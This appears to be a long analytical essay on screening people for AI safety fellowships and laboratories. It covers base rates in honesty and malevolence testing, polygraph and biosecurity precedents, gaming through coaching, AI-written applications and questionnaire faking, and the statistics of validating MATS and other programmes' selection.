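Honesty tests rank people who mostly fall in the ordinary range. A laboratory may also want to find the very few who would steal a model or deliberately cause a disaster. This is hard even with an accurate test, because nearly everyone who takes it is harmless, so false alarms can outnumber correct identifications.

Suppose that one person in 200 is dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of dangerous people and 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 people:

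- 50 are dangerous, and the test flags 40 of them
- 9,950 are not, and the test flags about 498 of them
- the share of flagged people who are dangerous is 40 / (40 + 498) ≈ 7%

About 93% of the people flagged would be harmless, and ten dangerous people would pass. These numbers are invented and more favorable to the test than any existing evidence justifies.

Whether such a test would be worth using depends on what happens to the people it flags. If a laboratory dismissed employees for failing it, it would wrong about twelve harmless people for every dangerous one it removed. A fellowship with 17 applicants per place loses much less by turning away an extra 5%. If it picked 126 fellows without regard to character, the chance of admitting at least one dangerous person would be about 47%. If it picked only from those who passed the test, the chance would be about 12%. The test could therefore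 be a reasonable way to screen applicants even though it would be a terrible basis for accusing anyone. A fellowship would have to keep the results secret so that failing didn't amount to an accusation, and applicants would probably guess them anyway.

The US National Research Council made a similar calculation in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), its review of a device that records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while someone answers questions. The Council imagined 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph with an AUC of 0.90, which was generous. If examiners set the threshold to catch eight spies, they would also flag 1,598 innocent people. If they raised it enough to flag only 39 innocent people, they would catch just two spies.

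The council found 57 studies good enough to estimate how accurate polygraphs are. Most were laboratory experiments about a specific incident, such as a mock theft, in which examiners knew what to ask about. Screening is harder because the questions have to cover anything a person might have done or do later. The council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for the government to rely on in screening employees, though it accepted that the prospect of an examination might deter some people or prompt confessions.

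#### Laboratories that handle dangerous germs

Biologists have faced a problem closer to that of AI laboratories, since anyone dangerous would be a trained scientist with legitimate access. In 2008 the FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. The government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether everyone who worked with the most dangerous germs and toxins should have to join a personnel reliability programme. Such programmes, which the US military uses for people who handle nuclear weapons, combine background investigations, medical and psychological evaluation, drug tests and continuing observation by supervisors.

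In 2009 the board advised against a national requirement. It found little evidence that measures such as psychological testing would identify the rare scientist who intended harm, and worried that the burden would drive good people out of the research. It preferred to strengthen existing background checks and encourage a culture in which colleagues report worrying behaviour.

The board's decision could be wrong for AI, because a copied model spreads more easily than a stolen vial and a laboratory may have to trust fewer people with access to the model. But evidence would be just as scarce for AI. Very few scientists have ever deliberately released a pathogen, so no one could check a test against enough cases to learn what those scientists had in common.

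#### Measures of malevolence

One proposal is to look for a general disposition instead of a particular crime. Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that people who are unusually narcissistic, psychopathic, manipulative or sadistic could do immense damage if they controlled powerful AI. According to *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature* (2017), a review of many studies, these "dark traits" overlap substantially. One measure might therefore capture much of what they share.

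Most existing measures are interviews or questionnaires, and a clever malevolent person can lie in both, so Althaus and Baumann want measures that resist manipulation. They consider reports from former colleagues harder to manipulate than a candidate's own answers, though a charming or threatening person may influence the colleagues too. For the longer term, they suggest recording how the brain responds to other people's pain. They compare the way such a measure might be used to a security clearance, for which investigators interview former spouses and neighbours. Society tolerates that intrusion for a few posts because so much depends on them. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, mentions requiring that holders of political office not be malevolent.

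Althaus and Baumann also point out that a brain measure must be built from examples. Researchers find psychopaths mainly in prisons and clinics, where impulsive people are likely to end up. The most dangerous person in a laboratory would be patient and self-controlled, so a measure built from prisoners could miss that person, and the study would not reveal the error. *Reimagining Malevolence* also criticizes current instruments for identifying the most visibly harmful people instead of the most harmful.

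About four years after the original proposal, *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence* found little progress but suggested testing staff at AI laboratories, starting with smaller companies. It cited the US government's heavy use of polygraphs as an encouraging precedent. The precedent is also worrying, because it shows that an institution will adopt an unreliable test. A psychologist whose doctoral thesis was on the subject replied that measures harder to manipulate tend to be much noisier. In his experience, a questionnaire that people can fake still predicts individual behaviour better than the alternatives.

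Clare_Diane is more hopeful and favours measuring pupil dilation. Most people's pupils widen within two seconds of seeing something distressing, and hardly anyone can control that response. She cites a study of 82 men in secure psychiatric hospitals, in which those with strongly psychopathic personalities showed less widening, and another of 73 prisoners, in which the correlations were weak. She considers both studies too small to be useful alone. Their subjects had also all been caught, and may differ from people who haven't been.

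She would like to combine several measures whose errors are unrelated, which could help a great deal in principle. If the people flagged by the test in the example took a second test that was equally accurate and made independent errors, it would flag 32 dangerous people and 25 harmless ones. More than half of those flagged twice would be dangerous, although 18 of the 50 dangerous people would now be missed. However, if an unusual but harmless temperament causes errors on both tests, the second will repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

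The answer also depends on how many people count as dangerous. *What is malevolence?* reports that about 3% of people who took an online test of dark traits gave answers that would be concerning from someone with influence over powerful AI. If 3% of applicants are dangerous, a third of those the test in the example flags are dangerous, instead of 7%. The improvement comes partly from defining "dangerous" more loosely, since most people who give concerning answers will never do anything terrible. In one set of more than 37,000 responses, over 16% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant suffering with them, which is too many for any fellowship to exclude every applicant who gives that answer.

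Someone can be sincerely committed to a good cause and still have dark traits. *What is malevolence?* argues that some narcissistic people genuinely believe they alone can save the world, and that anyone who disagrees deserves to be crushed. A mentor might give such a person top marks for mission alignment. It is just as easy to mistake a lack of malice for good character. The researcher with the hidden bug wished nobody harm, so she would have passed even a perfect test for malevolence.

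### People at the top, and the case for checks

The leaders of AI laboratories decide what gets built, so their character matters most. It is also the hardest to test, because nobody can make them sit an examination. People in AI safety have had to judge them from conversations and public conduct, and some admit that they can't. Oliver Habryka, explaining why he was closing a shared office for AI safety researchers, wrote that he was only marginally better at telling the moral character of Anthropic's leadership from that of the leadership of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had recently collapsed. He was describing the limits of his own judgement, not judging either company. He had spent years in the same small community as many of the people involved, so outsiders are unlikely to judge them better.

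A commenter in a later discussion of AI companies argued that leaders' intentions matter less than how readily they take dangerous steps to gain power. Another replied that sound judgement is also key, including how well leaders predict events and change their minds when the evidence changes. These qualities are easier to observe from outside than intentions are, because anyone can compare a leader's recorded forecasts and promises with what followed. But a record made while the stakes were modest may not predict what a leader does when the stakes become enormous.

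In an interview that Clare_Diane quotes, the philosopher William MacAskill says that instead of asking whether someone is a bad person, he now puts more weight on the oversight, feedback and incentives that the person faces. Such checks work on everyone. If a second researcher had rerun the experiment from the original code before the report went to the government, she would probably have found the bug, and nobody would have had to judge whether the first researcher was dishonest or merely careless. The same check might have caught the lawyer's mistake, although he was honest.

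Milgram's experiments also support this view. When two authority figures gave participants contradictory orders, the participants stopped almost immediately. They were presumably no more compassionate than the people in other versions who went on to the highest level, but they had someone in the room who disagreed with the order to continue.

Checks fail when the checkers share the same weakness. Suppose one researcher in 20 would suppress a result that hurt the cause. If two independently chosen researchers review a report of such a result, both would suppress it in only one case in 400. But if the two are friends who both believe that the government must act, the second may stay silent for the same reason as the first, and the chance could be close to one in 20 again. This is more likely in a laboratory that selects only people committed to a single view of the danger. Outside reviewers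 with different loyalties would protect the laboratory better than more personality tests.

Clare_Diane agrees that governance matters but denies that it can fully protect an organisation from malevolent people. She cites a review of scandals at non-profits, in which researchers had studied only organisation-level preventive measures, such as audits and internal controls. She would add measures aimed at individuals. Her objection is strongest for leaders, who, unlike junior researchers, may be able to replace the auditor, choose the board or redefine what needs approval.

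Outsiders can therefore learn something about a leader's restraint from how he treats checks he could avoid. He might give an independent group access to unreleased models and the right to publish what it finds, or accept a board with the power to dismiss him. As with resignations, such acts are informative only if he stands to lose something by them. A leader who wants to look trustworthy has every reason to accept an auditor who has never objected to anything, since he risks little by doing so.

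## Coaching, cheating and faking

When a fellowship selects people by a test, applicants have a reason to raise their scores without improving the quality the test is supposed to measure. This is called *gaming*, and it includes taking coaching, getting forbidden help and giving false answers. A measure tends to stop working once people are rewarded for doing well on it, which is known as Goodhart's law.

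### How much damage gaming does

Suppose that each applicant's score is the sum of two unrelated parts:

score = competence + gaming

Both parts follow bell curves, and competence has a variance of 1. If gaming has a variance of *v* and a fellowship admits the top 5% of scorers, their average competence, in standard deviations above the pool, is

2.06 / √(1 + *v*)

where 2.06 is the average of the top 5% of a bell curve.

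| Variance of gaming | Correlation between score and competence | Average competence of those admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 1.84 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.92 |

Gaming harms selection only because people differ in how much of it they do. If every applicant took the same coaching course and gained the same number of points, they would waste their money but stay in the same order. But suppose 10% of applicants cheat, each gaining one standard deviation on a test that otherwise measures competence perfectly. The cheats would take about 40% of the places. The average competence of those admitted would fall only from 2.06 to 1.89 standard deviations above the applicant average, so the fellowship might not notice.

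Test developers can miss the problem too, because they often validate a test on volunteers who have nothing to gain from a high score. If the test correlates 0.50 with later performance among volunteers who don't game it, the correlation falls to 0.35 among applicants whose gaming is unrelated to performance and doubles the variance of the scores.

This model assumes that gaming is unrelated to competence, so choosing the highest scorers still helps however much people game. If able people are also better at gaming, with a correlation of 0.3, the average competence in the third row rises from 1.46 to 1.66. For a test of honesty, the correlation is probably negative, because dishonest people are more willing to cheat. At a correlation of −0.5, the people admitted would average only 1.03 standard deviations above the pool in honesty. If the standard deviation of gaming were also more than twice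 that of honesty, the people admitted would be less honest, on average, than the pool.

### AI-written applications

Language models have made it easy to game tests. While selecting its summer 2026 cohort, MATS gave 393 people a research-taste test, which modestly predicts whom mentors choose, and flagged 24 of them for misusing AI. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, those 24 averaged 64.2, nearly the same as the 64.4 averaged by the 55 people whose answers exceeded expectations. The next group averaged 53.2.

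Mentors ranked three of the 24 people MATS flagged, or 12%, compared with 47% of the top group. The flags therefore seem to have worked for those 24, though some of them may have been innocent. If MATS missed another 24, many of them would probably have landed in the top group, and mentors would have had no warning.

AI-written text was much more common in the rest of the application. For *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, MATS ran applicants' answers through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Of 2,104 applicants, 772 (37%) had at least one answer that Pangram rated as very probably AI-written. Pangram flagged about half of the answers for the Technical Governance track and just over a third of those for the Empirical track.

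AI-written text didn't seem to help applicants. Nearly all of them submitted a written explanation for one particular part of the application. Streams ranked 5.1% of the 430 people whose explanation Pangram flagged as AI-written, compared with 9.7% of the 1,546 whose explanation looked human. MATS can't tell whether reviewers marked AI text down or weaker applicants relied on it more.

Using a language model isn't always cheating, either, since an applicant may have good ideas but poor English. René Kizilcec, a professor who studies technology in education, told QS Insights' *The Dispatch* that AI detectors are generally unreliable and biased against non-native English speakers. He also said admissions officers do only slightly better than chance at spotting AI use. MATS recommends making its rules on AI use more explicit, which would at least separate people who knowingly broke a rule from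 people who didn't know there was one.

*Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) studied 697 applicants for teaching fellowships in Ghana, about 60% of whom used text from a language model in their essays. Human graders gave those essays significantly higher scores, but the gap halved as the graders gained practice and grew sceptical.

Their scepticism may not have improved their choices. For a random third of applicants, GPT-4 alone decided who advanced to interviews. It didn't mark AI text down, yet the share of applicants eventually hired was 11 percentage points higher than when humans decided. Part of that gain could come from GPT-4 advancing more people. Across the experiment, 71% of applicants were invited to interviews, compared with about half in a typical year.

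Coaching leaves fewer traces than AI text. The nearest evidence from MATS is about returning applicants, who made up 26% of the summer 2026 applicants. MATS found that they did better than first-timers, mostly by getting through the early stages. The gap was much smaller among applicants who reached the mentors. One would expect this if people learn to write a good application without becoming better researchers. But MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* points out that returning applicants' thinking about AI safety may have developed between applications, and that people who came close the first time may be more likely to try again.

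### Faking on questionnaires

An applicant can also ask a language model to fill in a personality questionnaire. Fu and Shi (2025), in *You Are Rejected!*, gave 12 models a questionnaire used to hire software engineers, which asks applicants to rate their agreement with statements from 1 to 9. For 11 of the models, the typical answer was more than two points from the employer's preferred one. Fu and Shi conclude that all 12 would fail.

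The models tended to describe a generic ideal worker, but the employer wanted a less conventional profile. For example, its preferred answer to "I long for success" was 3. The models' answers were also similar to one another, with correlations mostly above 0.7, so an employer might recognise applicants who had copied them. However, each model answered a single questionnaire once, and newer models have since replaced those tested. An applicant might also get better answers by telling a model what the employer was looking for.

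Earlier models could not reliably imitate a personality even when instructed to. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025) tested whether several of them could answer as someone high or low in a particular trait. None did so consistently, although GPT-4o could for extraversion and agreeableness.

People can fake a questionnaire without a language model. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (Martínez and Salgado, 2021) summarises the earlier research. In experiments, people told to fake scored 0.50 standard deviations higher than people who weren't, and 0.70 higher than they did themselves without the instruction. Three reviews of real hiring found that applicants scored 0.30, 0.53 and 0.70 standard deviations higher than non-applicants. A shift of 0.53 would put the average applicant at about the 70th percentile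 of non-applicants.

Some of that gap might exist because applicants really are more conscientious than other people. But *Testing personality in student selection* cites a review of 20 studies that tested the same people twice, once with high stakes and once with low stakes. Their scores were moderately higher when the stakes were high.

Researchers disagree about how much faking harms selection. Martínez and Salgado write that it makes questionnaires worse at predicting performance. Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues (2018), in *The “g” in Faking*, start from an earlier finding that it doesn't. They suggest that faking well takes intelligence, because the applicant has to work out how the ideal candidate would answer. If they are right, a conscientiousness questionnaire could still predict job performance even if faking had made it partly a measure of intelligence. That might not matter to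 an employer who only wanted good performance, but a laboratory that used a questionnaire to find honest people would be selecting intelligent people who lied, and couldn't detect the mistake from its performance data.

These results come from personality questionnaires. Integrity tests that ask directly about theft are probably at least as easy to fake, since applicants can see which answer the employer wants.

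*Forced-choice* questionnaires are meant to make faking harder. Applicants choose between statements that sound equally good, such as "I work hard" and "I stay calm", instead of rating how well each one describes them. In one study that Martínez and Salgado cite, faking raised scores by 0.96 standard deviations on an ordinary questionnaire and by 0.26 on a forced-choice one. In another study, people faked both kinds to a similar degree.

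Scoring also affects how well a questionnaire resists faking. In a fully *ipsative* questionnaire, every point for one trait comes at the expense of another. The scores show whether a person is more hard-working than calm, but not whether she is more hard-working than the next applicant. *Quasi-ipsative* questionnaires relax this rule enough to allow comparisons between people. Martínez and Salgado found that they also resist faking better, with a shift in conscientiousness of 0.49 compared with 1.27 for ipsative ones. But 0.49 is well within the range that the earlier reviews found for applicants on mostly ordinary questionnaires. The shift among real applicants should be smaller, because the 0.49 figure includes experiments in which people were told to fake, but the format still doesn't come close to eliminating faking.

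### Has greater selectivity improved MATS?

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd, who co-leads the MATS fellowship, argued that AI safety can grow quickly without lowering its quality, because programs like his can keep their standards high. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, replied that filtering isn't that simple, because people who are turned away think they deserve a place and some will try to get in by misleading the selectors. He argued that this makes every source of evidence about applicants less reliable.

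Kidd answered that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years. Habryka thought it "very very obvious" that the typical participant had become worse, and that MATS couldn't see this because it was the main target of people optimising for appearances. He claimed that by the end of a program half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival.

Kidd rejected that claim, saying that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and that measures of technical ability such as mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had consistently risen. Habryka replied that his theory predicted a falling acceptance rate, since a more desirable program attracts more people who game their applications.

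The acceptance rate can't settle the argument, but the gaming model shows how much gaming Habryka's view requires. With a gaming variance of 0.25, admitting the top 4.3% of applicants instead of the top 33% would raise the average competence of those admitted from 0.98 to 1.90 standard deviations above the pool's average. That gain would disappear if the variance of gaming rose to about 3.7, nearly four times that of competence, or if it rose to 1 and the average applicant became half a standard deviation less competent. Gaming alone is therefore unlikely to explain a decline, but gaming combined with a weaker pool might.

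Mentor ratings are a more direct check on Kidd's claim. The table combines ratings from MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* with application numbers from its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. Both are from the May 2026 analysis, which appeared after the exchange.

| Cohort | Completed applications | Fellows with ratings | Fellows as share of applications | Mean rating | Rated 8 or higher |
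|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 1,184 | 95 | 8.0% | 7.20 | 22% |
| 7.0 | 878 | 76 | 8.7% | 7.34 | 33% |
| 8.0 | 1,454 | 106 | 7.3% | 7.16 | 25% |
| 9.0 | 1,296 | 93 | 7.2% | 7.52 | 40% |

MATS calls the ratings "remarkably stable" and sees no clear jump in quality. The ratings fell between cohorts 7.0 and 8.0, so they haven't risen consistently. But the share of fellows rated 8 or higher was 18 percentage points larger in cohort 9.0 than in 6.0, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so quality may have improved somewhat at the end. The rating forms also differed between cohorts, which could have produced a rise or hidden one.

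Kidd could still be right about the longer period. Judging by the fourth column, MATS became only slightly more selective over these four cohorts, so most of the fall from 33% must have come earlier, and the ratings can't show what effect that had. Mentors may also grade fellows against others they have supervised recently, which would keep the average near 7 even if every cohort were better than the last.

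The two men also value different things. Habryka suspected that ratings were rising because more mentors now wanted little besides machine learning skill. Kidd said this was basically correct and considered it good. Fellows could have become better engineers while understanding the dangers of AI less well, and an average of four scores would hide the change. MATS could test this by publishing the ratings for AI safety knowledge separately, and by comparing cohorts using only ratings from mentors who supervised in several of them. Habryka had wondered whether MATS had a breakdown of the ratings by mentor.

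Alternatively, the average may have risen while the number of outstanding people fell. In *Simon Lermen's Shortform*, Lermen recalls both more very impressive and more very incompetent people in cohort 4.0 than in 8.0, and guesses that quality slipped slightly overall. Suppose early fellows' scores averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, while later fellows' scores averaged 0.3 with a standard deviation of 1. Then 2.3% of the early fellows would score above 3, compared with 0.35% of the later ones. If a few people produce most of the valuable research, the early cohort would probably contribute more despite its lower average.

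### Defences

Supervised tests are the simplest way to prevent forbidden help. Pioneer Academics' *AI in College Admissions* (2026) reports that the French university Sciences Po has brought back timed entrance exams and that other institutions use live interviews or timed video answers. Pioneer has an interest in recommending supervision because it runs a selective program with supervised writing, but its suggestion to check only finalists and doubtful cases is sensible. Watching each of the 804 people in MATS's last stage for 20 minutes would take 268 hours, compared with 63 hours for only the 189 whom mentors ranked.

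Researchers now use AI in their daily work, so a supervised test without it leaves out part of the job. A fellowship could instead give everyone the same model and watch how they use it. Supervision also can't stop people from lying on a questionnaire or memorising good answers. A critic of Lermen's proposed closed-book exam on AI safety thought its questions would be easy to game.

Long observation makes pretence harder to keep up. The Ghanaian organisation spends a day watching applicants solve problems, work in groups and teach a mock class, and their essay scores no longer count. But people who know they are being watched adapt to what the observer can see. One MATS mentor notes that even when mentors want fellows to spend their time thinking, the fellows' careers benefit most from projects they can show to others. He has started choosing people who seem happy to think for the whole program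 without producing much they can show.

Selectors might also keep their criteria secret. The questionnaire that Fu and Shi used was hard for language models partly because its preferred answers were surprising. But criteria that favour surprising answers may be bad ones, and an honest, capable applicant could fail for the same reason as the models. Secrecy didn't protect the essays in Ghana, where applicants never saw the grading criteria but a language model could easily guess what a good answer would contain. Secret criteria also leak, especially when a quarter of applicants have been through the process before, and people with friends inside hear them first. It would be fairer to publish the qualities being tested and change the problems each year.

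Combining several measures can help more than any of these, provided that people can't game them all in the same way. If a fellowship averages four tests of competence, each with an independent gaming variance of 1, the variance of gaming in the average is 0.25. The people it admits then average 1.84 standard deviations above the pool, compared with 1.46 for one test. A supervised exercise, an inspection of old code and a confidential report from a former colleague are fairly close to independent, because an applicant would have to deceive the fellowship in three different ways. But if applicants use the same language model to write four essays, the gaming is largely the same in each, and the average of those admitted could stay close to 1.46.

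## Why no one has validated a measure, and what it would take

Fellowships could check how well their tests work, alone or in combination, because they keep applicants' scores and can often find out what applicants did next. No AI safety program is known to have published a full check of this kind. Programs can't remove some of the obstacles, because nobody can observe how much safer a researcher has made the world and experts disagree about which research helps. Other obstacles come from programs' own choices, such as never looking up what rejected applicants went on to do.

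The work is also changing. In late 2025, most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected connectors, who develop new research directions, to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over the daily running of experiments. A test that predicts who runs experiments well today may be out of date by the time anyone has validated it. Selectors could revalidate the test with each cohort, but this isn't common practice in the field. When a reader asked how well MATS's similar report from 2024 had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't expressly assessed this.

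### What programs publish

In 2026, Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, audited what 17 training programs in the field publish about their results. She used AI to search for figures and then checked each one against the live page.

| What the program has done | Programs, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
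| Fixed its measures of success before a cohort began | 0 |
| Published the response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Published caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |
| Published a full cost per outcome | 1 |

The audit covers only what is public, so private studies may exist. Its 17 entries represent only 14 organisations, because Kairos, a nonprofit that trains people for careers in AI safety, appears once under its own name and three times through programs it runs. Still, the zeros are striking because the programs already have most of what they need to validate their measures. According to Thomas-Walters, every program scores its applicants numerically, has their contact details and rejects most of them.

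Without this information, success rates are hard to interpret. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, reports that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't define such a role or give the number of graduates. MATS gives more detail, reporting that 46% of alumni from its first four programs answered a survey in 2024 and that 78% of the 72 who answered were working on alignment. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of those who didn't answer were working on alignment, to about 90%, if all of them were.

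AI Safety Camp, which groups newcomers into short research projects, is the only program in the audit that commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The assessors estimated that 5–10% of participants plausibly became safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. They warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested and might have found another way in. Ryan Kidd of MATS suggested that the camp paid for the assessment because its fundraising had largely failed, while better-funded programs had little reason to do the same. If he is right, funders get the least evidence from the best-funded programs.

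### Does the program work, or does the selection?

Thomas-Walters asked whether programs work, meaning whether people do better because they took part. Validating a selection test means finding out whether high scorers do better than low scorers when both get the same treatment. Suppose that someone could observe the share of people working in AI safety 18 months after applying to a fellowship, in four groups. (The figures are invented.)

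| | Admitted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 80% | 60% |
| Low scorers | 50% | 30% |

The program raises the share by 20 percentage points for both high and low scorers. The chances of high and low scorers differ by 30 points, whether or not they get in.

A fellowship that admits only high scorers and follows only its own fellows sees just the 80%. It would see the same figure if the program had no effect and high scorers had an 80% chance anyway. Following the rejected low scorers too would add the 30%, but the 50-point gap combines the program's effect with the difference the test detected. To separate the two, the fellowship needs to compare admitted and rejected applicants who had similar scores.

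A study could also test whether application scores predict later outcomes among rejected applicants alone, since none of them took part in the program. In summer 2026 MATS made no offer to 2,077 of its 2,203 applicants. A sample that large could reveal a correlation as small as 0.06 between score and outcome. However, if the outcome is getting a job in AI safety, employers may have read the same CVs as MATS, so the score would partly predict how selectors judge a CV. The study would therefore have to judge people's work as well as their job titles.

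One commenter on the audit argued that a program can help employers even if it changes nobody's career, because it saves them the effort of finding good candidates. That benefit depends entirely on how well the program selects. Alumni of MATS do report learning something. In a survey from the third quarter of 2025, 32 respondents credited the program with greater research or technical skill, 30 with a stronger CV and 24 with professional connections, according to MATS. (MATS's commentary ranks skill below the other two, which contradicts its own table.)

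### Objections and replies

Kidd's main objection in his reply to the audit was time. He expects AI to match human abilities within a few years, so he thinks every cohort counts, and MATS's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Thomas-Walters replied that urgency is a reason to study past applicants, because doing so doesn't require waiting or make any cohort worse. MATS has records of its 2024 applicants, who applied more than 18 months ago.

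The wait may also be shorter than it used to be. Kairos (2026) estimates that the most promising people in its programs now start to have an impact within 5 to 9 months, compared with one to three years when it was founded. That estimate could be too optimistic if Kairos recognises promising people partly by how quickly they get started.

Another commenter thought the programs obviously work, and would rather pay a talented manager to improve them, using a short-term measure of performance as the incentive. But the manager could then score better by admitting people who were about to get jobs anyway.

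Kidd also objected that volunteer mentors, not MATS, choose the fellows, and that the best mentors want to work only with the best applicants. MATS can't make them accept anyone and would risk losing them if it tried. This is a serious objection to experiments that assign fellows to mentors, but it doesn't apply to looking up what happened to applicants the mentors turned down.

It also doesn't prevent MATS from checking whether selectors agree with one another. A commenter who had hired technical staff in industry described a round that failed because the interviewers had different ideas of a strong candidate, and their combined score hid the disagreement. The commenter suggested comparing scores wherever two people had assessed the same application, and asking selectors to write down separately what they were looking for. According to MATS, at least three advisors rated all but one of the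 87 people who applied to be mentors for winter 2024–25, so it could already calculate how reliable those ratings were, without waiting for any outcome.

Some evaluations exist but remain private. Kidd says that Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety formerly called Open Philanthropy, has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of the funder's staff, cites the team's surveys and conversations with people in the field as evidence that past programs had large effects. One commenter suggested that publishing the funder's reasoning might distort its decisions. But while the evaluations stay private, other programs can't learn from them and outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Even a careful private evaluation may never have tested whether application scores predict anything, because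 a funder mainly needs to know which grant to make next.

Confidentiality can be partial. MATS at first kept the names of its 12 advisors secret to encourage candid ratings. After a reader objected that summary statistics gave outsiders little to audit, MATS named ten of the advisors but kept the individual ratings private. A funder could similarly publish its methods and overall results without the remarks about individuals.

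Evaluators are also scarce, according to Kidd. He would welcome an independent evaluator for AI safety, but thinks it would need people who understand the field's strategy in depth, and grantmakers already struggle to hire them. MATS also can't pay for an evaluator without a conflict of interest. Another commenter countered that evaluating impact is a separate skill that few people in AI safety have learned. Both could be right, and an evaluation specialist could design and run a study while safety researchers judge the outcomes. MATS could contribute its records, and someone else could pay.

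Privacy requires more care, because applicants gave their details to be considered for a place, not to have researchers follow their careers. Thomas-Walters says a program would need fresh consent or a documented legal justification for using old applications, and should replace names with codes. Asking for consent years later could also bias the results, because people with successful careers are probably more willing to agree. For future cohorts, she recommends adding a consent box to the application form. This avoids most of that bias because applicants don't yet know how their careers will go.

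The hardest objection to answer is that most of the value may come from a few exceptional people. An organiser at ML4Good, which trains newcomers to AI safety, runs a course of 15 mainly for the best three. We would learn nothing about those three by comparing the last person admitted with the first one rejected. Thomas-Walters replied that exceptional people would probably have entered the field anyway, so a program may make more difference to borderline applicants. That is plausible for entering the field, but a program can also change what people do once they are in it. Kidd quotes Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, as saying that Apollo would not exist without MATS.

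The organiser also claimed that nobody rated in the bottom tenth of those admitted had gone on to perform in the top tenth. If true, this is weak evidence that the ratings have some validity. Even if the ratings were useless, there would be about a 12% chance that none of 20 low-rated participants reached the top tenth. The comparison also leaves out people rejected because of their ratings, who had no chance to perform better than predicted.

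### How many people a study needs

A single cohort is usually too small to test a modest predictor. The number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation *r*, with the usual 5% false-alarm rate, is approximately

*n* = 3 + (2.80 / artanh *r*)²

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which is close to *r* itself when *r* is small. For a correlation of 0.2 the calculation gives

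3 + (2.80 / 0.2027)² ≈ 194

The formula also gives the smallest correlation that a study of a particular size has an 80% chance of detecting.

| Group | People | Smallest detectable correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A LASR Labs cohort | about 15 | 0.67 |
| An ARENA cohort | about 30 | 0.49 |
| A cohort of 60 | 60 | 0.35 |
| A recent MATS cohort | about 120 | 0.25 |
| One round of SPAR | about 500 | 0.12 |

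LASR Labs and ARENA are small training programs, and SPAR is a much larger one run by Kairos. Few hiring tests reach a correlation of 0.35 with job performance, so a program with 60 fellows would probably fail to detect that a useful test works.

These figures are optimistic. Suppose the true correlation is 0.2. If the outcome is a rating with a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation falls to 0.14 and the study needs about 390 people. If the aim is instead to predict who will be in the top tenth, because those people matter most, the study needs about 570, assuming that scores and performance follow bell curves. Admission also narrows the range of scores among fellows, which can almost erase a modest correlation, so even thousands of fellows might not be enough. Including rejected applicants restores the range and makes the sample larger.

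One commenter worried that a study would be too small to detect an effect and that readers would conclude the program had failed. Another replied that those readers would be misreading the statistics. To show that a correlation is negligible, a study has to rule out every value large enough to matter, and 60 people are too few for that.

### Cut-offs and lotteries

Thomas-Walters proposes a method called *regression discontinuity*, which estimates a program's effect on applicants at the admission cut-off. Suppose a program admits everyone who scores 70 or more. Applicants with higher scores would probably do better even without the program, so simply comparing admitted and rejected applicants would overstate its effect. The evaluator instead fits one line to the outcomes of applicants below 70 and another to the outcomes of those at or above it, then compares the two lines at 70. If the first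 line gives a success rate of 50% there and the second gives 65%, the program raised the success rate by 15 percentage points for applicants at the cut-off.

The jump between the lines measures the program's effect, and their slopes are evidence about the test. If neither line rises with the score, the score didn't predict the outcome. The method assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at 70, which would be false if selectors had raised their favourites' scores to get them past the cut-off. It also needs more people than a lottery would, 1 / (1 − 2/π) ≈ 2.75 times as many if scores follow a bell curve and the cut-off is in the middle.

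Applying the method to MATS would be difficult, because passing the cut-off on the composite score only means that mentors will consider an applicant. In summer 2026, excluding Neel Nanda's trainees, MATS let through 118 applicants who had missed the cut-off, and streams ranked 11% of them, according to MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*. About two-thirds of all ranked applicants received offers, so being considered gives a borderline applicant perhaps a 7% chance of a place. If a place raised someone's chance of success by 20 percentage points, the success rate would jump by only about 1.5 points at the cut-off. Detecting that jump would take roughly 35,000 applicants, all close to the cut-off.

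A better comparison would be among people who reached the end of the selection process. According to MATS, mentors ranked 189 people for the same cohort, and about 63 of them went on a waiting list. Comparing these 63 with the 126 who received offers could detect a difference of about 20 percentage points in the share still working in AI safety. The people on the waiting list were probably slightly weaker candidates, which would make MATS look more effective than it is.

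A lottery would remove that bias. MATS could admit the applicants its mentors were sure about, reject the clearly unsuitable and draw lots among the rest. Any later difference between winners and losers that was too large to be chance would be the program's effect on borderline applicants. If 92 people drew lots for 46 places in each cohort, data from one cohort would be enough to detect a difference of about 29 percentage points, and data from five cohorts would be enough to detect one of about 13.

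Kidd fears that choosing even marginally worse fellows could have massive consequences, especially by wasting the best mentors' time. But in its own analysis, MATS calls fine-grained ranking within the top fifth of applicants "largely guesswork".

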